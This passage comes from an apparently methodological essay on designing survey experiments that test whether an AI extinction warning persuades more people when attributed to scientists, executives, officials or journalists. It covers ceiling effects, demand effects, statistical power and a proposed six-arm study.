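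Naming the speaker also has a disadvantage, because a result for Sam Altman may not hold for other executives. Researchers can use several people of each kind, but three are not enough. Suppose persuasiveness varies among scientists, and among executives, with an SD of 0.1 on the outcome scale. With three of each, the choice of names alone adds a standard error of about 0.08 to the estimated difference between scientists and executives, and recruiting more participants does not reduce it. With 20 of each, it falls to 0.03. Generic labels avoid this problem, so they suit questions about scientists and executives in general. A campaigner who already has a particular person in mind should test that person's name.

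Brutger and colleagues found that extra detail weakened effects, apparently because participants remembered the key information less well. This is a reason to keep an AI warning short and its attribution prominent.

A speaker may also seem unlikely to have said the words. A government minister rarely says that AI could kill everyone, and a company executive rarely calls for a halt to the company's own work. Participants who doubt that the quotation is real may ignore it, and if they doubt one speaker's quotation more than another's, the experiment partly measures plausibility. Researchers can ask a separate group beforehand how likely each speaker is to make the statement. It is better to find real people of each speaker type who are willing to sign the text before the survey begins, which also avoids deceiving participants. If nobody suitable will sign, researchers can describe the situation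 as hypothetical. Brutger and colleagues found no evidence that doing so changed the results of any of their three experiments.

### Ceiling effects

Questions about concern can have the same ceiling effect as Chapman and Li's question about regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. If an experiment measures only whether people are concerned, nearly all of any increase has to come from that 25%.

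Suppose a scientist's warning persuades one in five of these people and an executive's persuades one in ten. The scientist is then twice as persuasive, but concern rises to 78% in the scientist's group and 75.5% in the executive's. Researchers would need about 4,500 people in each group for 80% power to detect this 2.5-point difference. Differences on general policy questions would be even harder to detect. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 7% said it was not. If the warnings persuaded the same proportions of those 7%, researchers would need about 23,000 people in each group.

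Mentioning a policy's drawback doesn't necessarily leave room for a warning to raise support. In the poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Stronger measures leave more room. When asked what US companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. A persuasive warning could move people from preferring a slowdown to preferring a stop. Similarly, only 38% were "very concerned" about human survival, so an experiment that records how concerned people are can detect changes among the 35% who were "somewhat concerned". A scale from 0 to 100 would record smaller changes still, provided that most people don't start near the top.

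The poll also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An ordinary sample will therefore include few people who trust these executives, and researchers may have to recruit more of them to learn how they react to an executive's warning. This low trust does not limit how much effect such a warning can have.

### Forced reading and earlier warnings

Survey participants have to read the warning, or at least have it on their screen. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with two real government announcements made on the same subjects at about the same time. The information in the surveys increased participants' knowledge and changed their attitudes. The real announcements had a discernible effect only among people who had come across them.

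Zhang's experiment used forced viewing, so it did not measure how well each speaker attracts readers, which could reverse a ranking of speakers. Suppose 20% of people open an article when the headline mentions a scientist, and their concern rises by 0.15 SD. When the headline mentions a popular influencer, 40% open it, but their concern rises by only 0.10 SD. The scientist would rank higher in a standard experiment, but the average effect on everyone who sees the headline is 0.03 SD for the scientist and 0.04 SD for the influencer. Researchers can measure how many readers each speaker attracts by showing people a page of headlines, varying the speaker in one of them, and recording who clicks on it.

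Many participants have also heard warnings about AI before. Quinnipiac's pollsters interviewed people after news reports about rogue AI agents, and a control group recruited at that time would have heard the same news. An experiment therefore estimates the effect of one more warning rather than a first one. This matters most for famous speakers. People who admire Hinton may have changed their minds in 2023, in which case another warning from him would add little, even if his earlier ones had a large effect.

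These experiments measure the effect of one more warning, which is what a campaigner planning the next one needs to know. They would give a misleadingly small estimate of how much speakers have shaped opinion over several years. It helps to ask participants at the start what they have already heard, include a recent fact that few of them know, and repeat the experiment as public awareness grows.

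### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Most direct tests suggest that this is a minor problem in online surveys. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to answer as expected did not consistently change them. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), with 2,254 participants, found that telling people the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study's purpose but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews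 the evidence from experimental economics and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* provides some contrary evidence. It combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately hinted at the hypothesis. On average, the hints moved answers in the expected direction by 0.21 SD (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31), although results varied widely. An effect of that size would be larger than most plausible effects of changing the attributed source of an AI risk warning.

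However, a demand effect distorts a source effect only if it differs between the speakers. Participants who read one warning may guess that the researchers want them to worry about AI, and may exaggerate their concern to help. They will do so whether the warning names a scientist or an executive, so the exaggeration inflates both message effects and largely cancels out when researchers subtract one from the other. Participants would distort the source effect only if they realised that the study was about speakers, which is unlikely when each person sees only one speaker. It is more likely in a study like Liu and colleagues', which showed every student posts from both experts and non-experts.

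Researchers can still reveal the experiment's purpose if, like Brodeur and colleagues, they ask participants to identify the speaker immediately after the warning. They should save this question for the end. If they are still concerned, they can tell a random subset of participants the expected result and measure how much the source effect changes. The World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* describes seven online experiments with 19,000 participants that used a similar method to estimate bounds on the size of demand effects.

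### Time, replies and many outcomes

Nearly all the AI experiments measured opinions once, within minutes of the warning, before any source effect had time to fade. A second survey a month later would show how much of the effect remains, but some people will not return. If more people drop out after reading one speaker's warning than another's, the groups may no longer be comparable, so researchers should report how many people returned in each group.

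Most participants also heard only one side. Outside a survey, someone usually disputes a warning about extinction, and the reply may make some speakers less persuasive than others. An executive might be as persuasive as a scientist until a critic points out that the executive's company benefits from the publicity. Researchers can test this by showing half of the participants assigned to each speaker the same reply from an AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

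Testing many outcomes produces chance findings, and the fridge result in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues may be one. A simple correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With their 28 comparisons between sources, the threshold becomes 0.0018, far below the fridge result's p-value of 0.036. Choosing one or two main outcomes in advance and treating the others as exploratory is better.

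### A design for the main question

The following experiment would test whether a warning of human extinction changes more minds when it comes from scientists than when it comes from companies, governments or journalists. It would have six arms of 2,000 people each:

| Arm | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | An unrelated text of the same length |
| No source | The warning alone |
| Scientists | The warning from "university scientists who study AI" |
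| Executives | The warning from "executives of AI companies" |
| Officials | The warning from "government officials responsible for AI" |
| Journalists | The warning from "journalists who investigate AI" |

The warning could be: "Companies may soon build AI systems that can outwit the people in charge of them. If people lost control of such a system, it could cause human extinction. The law should stop companies from building more powerful systems until independent experts have shown that people can control them." The last sentence proposes a remedy because Kim's articles about flooding did not mention one and barely affected support for policy.

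All four attributions would say that the speakers gave the warning "on the basis of their own work", because participants might otherwise assume that the journalists were only reporting what scientists had found. The researchers would first ask several speakers of each kind to sign the text, so that every attribution would be true. With generic labels, the results would apply to kinds of speaker rather than to particular celebrities.

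Half of the people in each of the five warning arms would read two extra sentences about a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face. This would test whether the speaker matters less when a warning includes evidence.

A week before the warning, participants would take a first survey on several public issues. It would include questions about their trust in each kind of speaker, their politics, what they had heard about AI risk, and the two main outcomes. These outcomes are how concerned they are that AI will cause human extinction and how strongly they support the proposed law, both rated from 0 to 100. The researchers would first try both outcome questions on a small sample and reword them if most answers were near the top of the scale.

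Asking for opinions beforehand makes the estimates more precise, as Clifford, Sheagley and Piston argue in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. But people may try to be consistent with their first answer. Clifford and colleagues found little sign of this, though *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion is based on six experiments with convenience samples. Leaving a week between the surveys should reduce any pressure to be consistent.

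In the second survey, participants would read their assigned text and answer the two main questions again. They could then send their representative a message supporting the law. Questions about the speaker's credibility and identity would come last.

In a third survey four weeks later, participants would answer the main questions without any reminder of the warning. Half of them would then read the critic's reply and answer again.

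The main analysis would compare the scientists with each of the other three kinds of speaker on both outcomes, for a total of six tests. It would keep all participants in their assigned arms, whether or not they remembered the speaker. Correcting for six tests raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to about 3.5, but if answers a week apart correlated at 0.6, adjusting for the first answer would remove 36% of the variance (0.6²). The minimum detectable effect would then be 3.5 × √(2 × 0.64/2,000), or about 0.09 SD. If 30% of participants dropped out before the third survey, it would rise to about 0.11 SD.

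The experiment would be informative even if it found no difference. If scientists and executives were equally persuasive in the second survey, the 95% interval for the source effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.05 SD. Effects that small would give campaigners reason to choose their speakers on other grounds. For moderation by trust, or for the difference between warnings with and without evidence, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.14 SD for a single planned test. The experiment could therefore detect a scientist's advantage that grows from 0.03 SD among people with low trust to 0.17 SD among people with high trust, but not a smaller increase.

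A separate group would show whether the speaker affects how many people choose to read the warning. These participants would see ten headlines, including one about the warning that names a randomly chosen speaker, and could open any they liked. With about 1,100 people per speaker, researchers could detect the difference if 20% opened the article for one speaker and 25% for another.

None of this would be unusually expensive. At the 75 cents that Brodeur and colleagues paid for a five-minute survey, 12,000 people taking three surveys each would receive $27,000 in total. Recruiting a nationally representative sample and persuading people to return for the third survey would each add to the cost.
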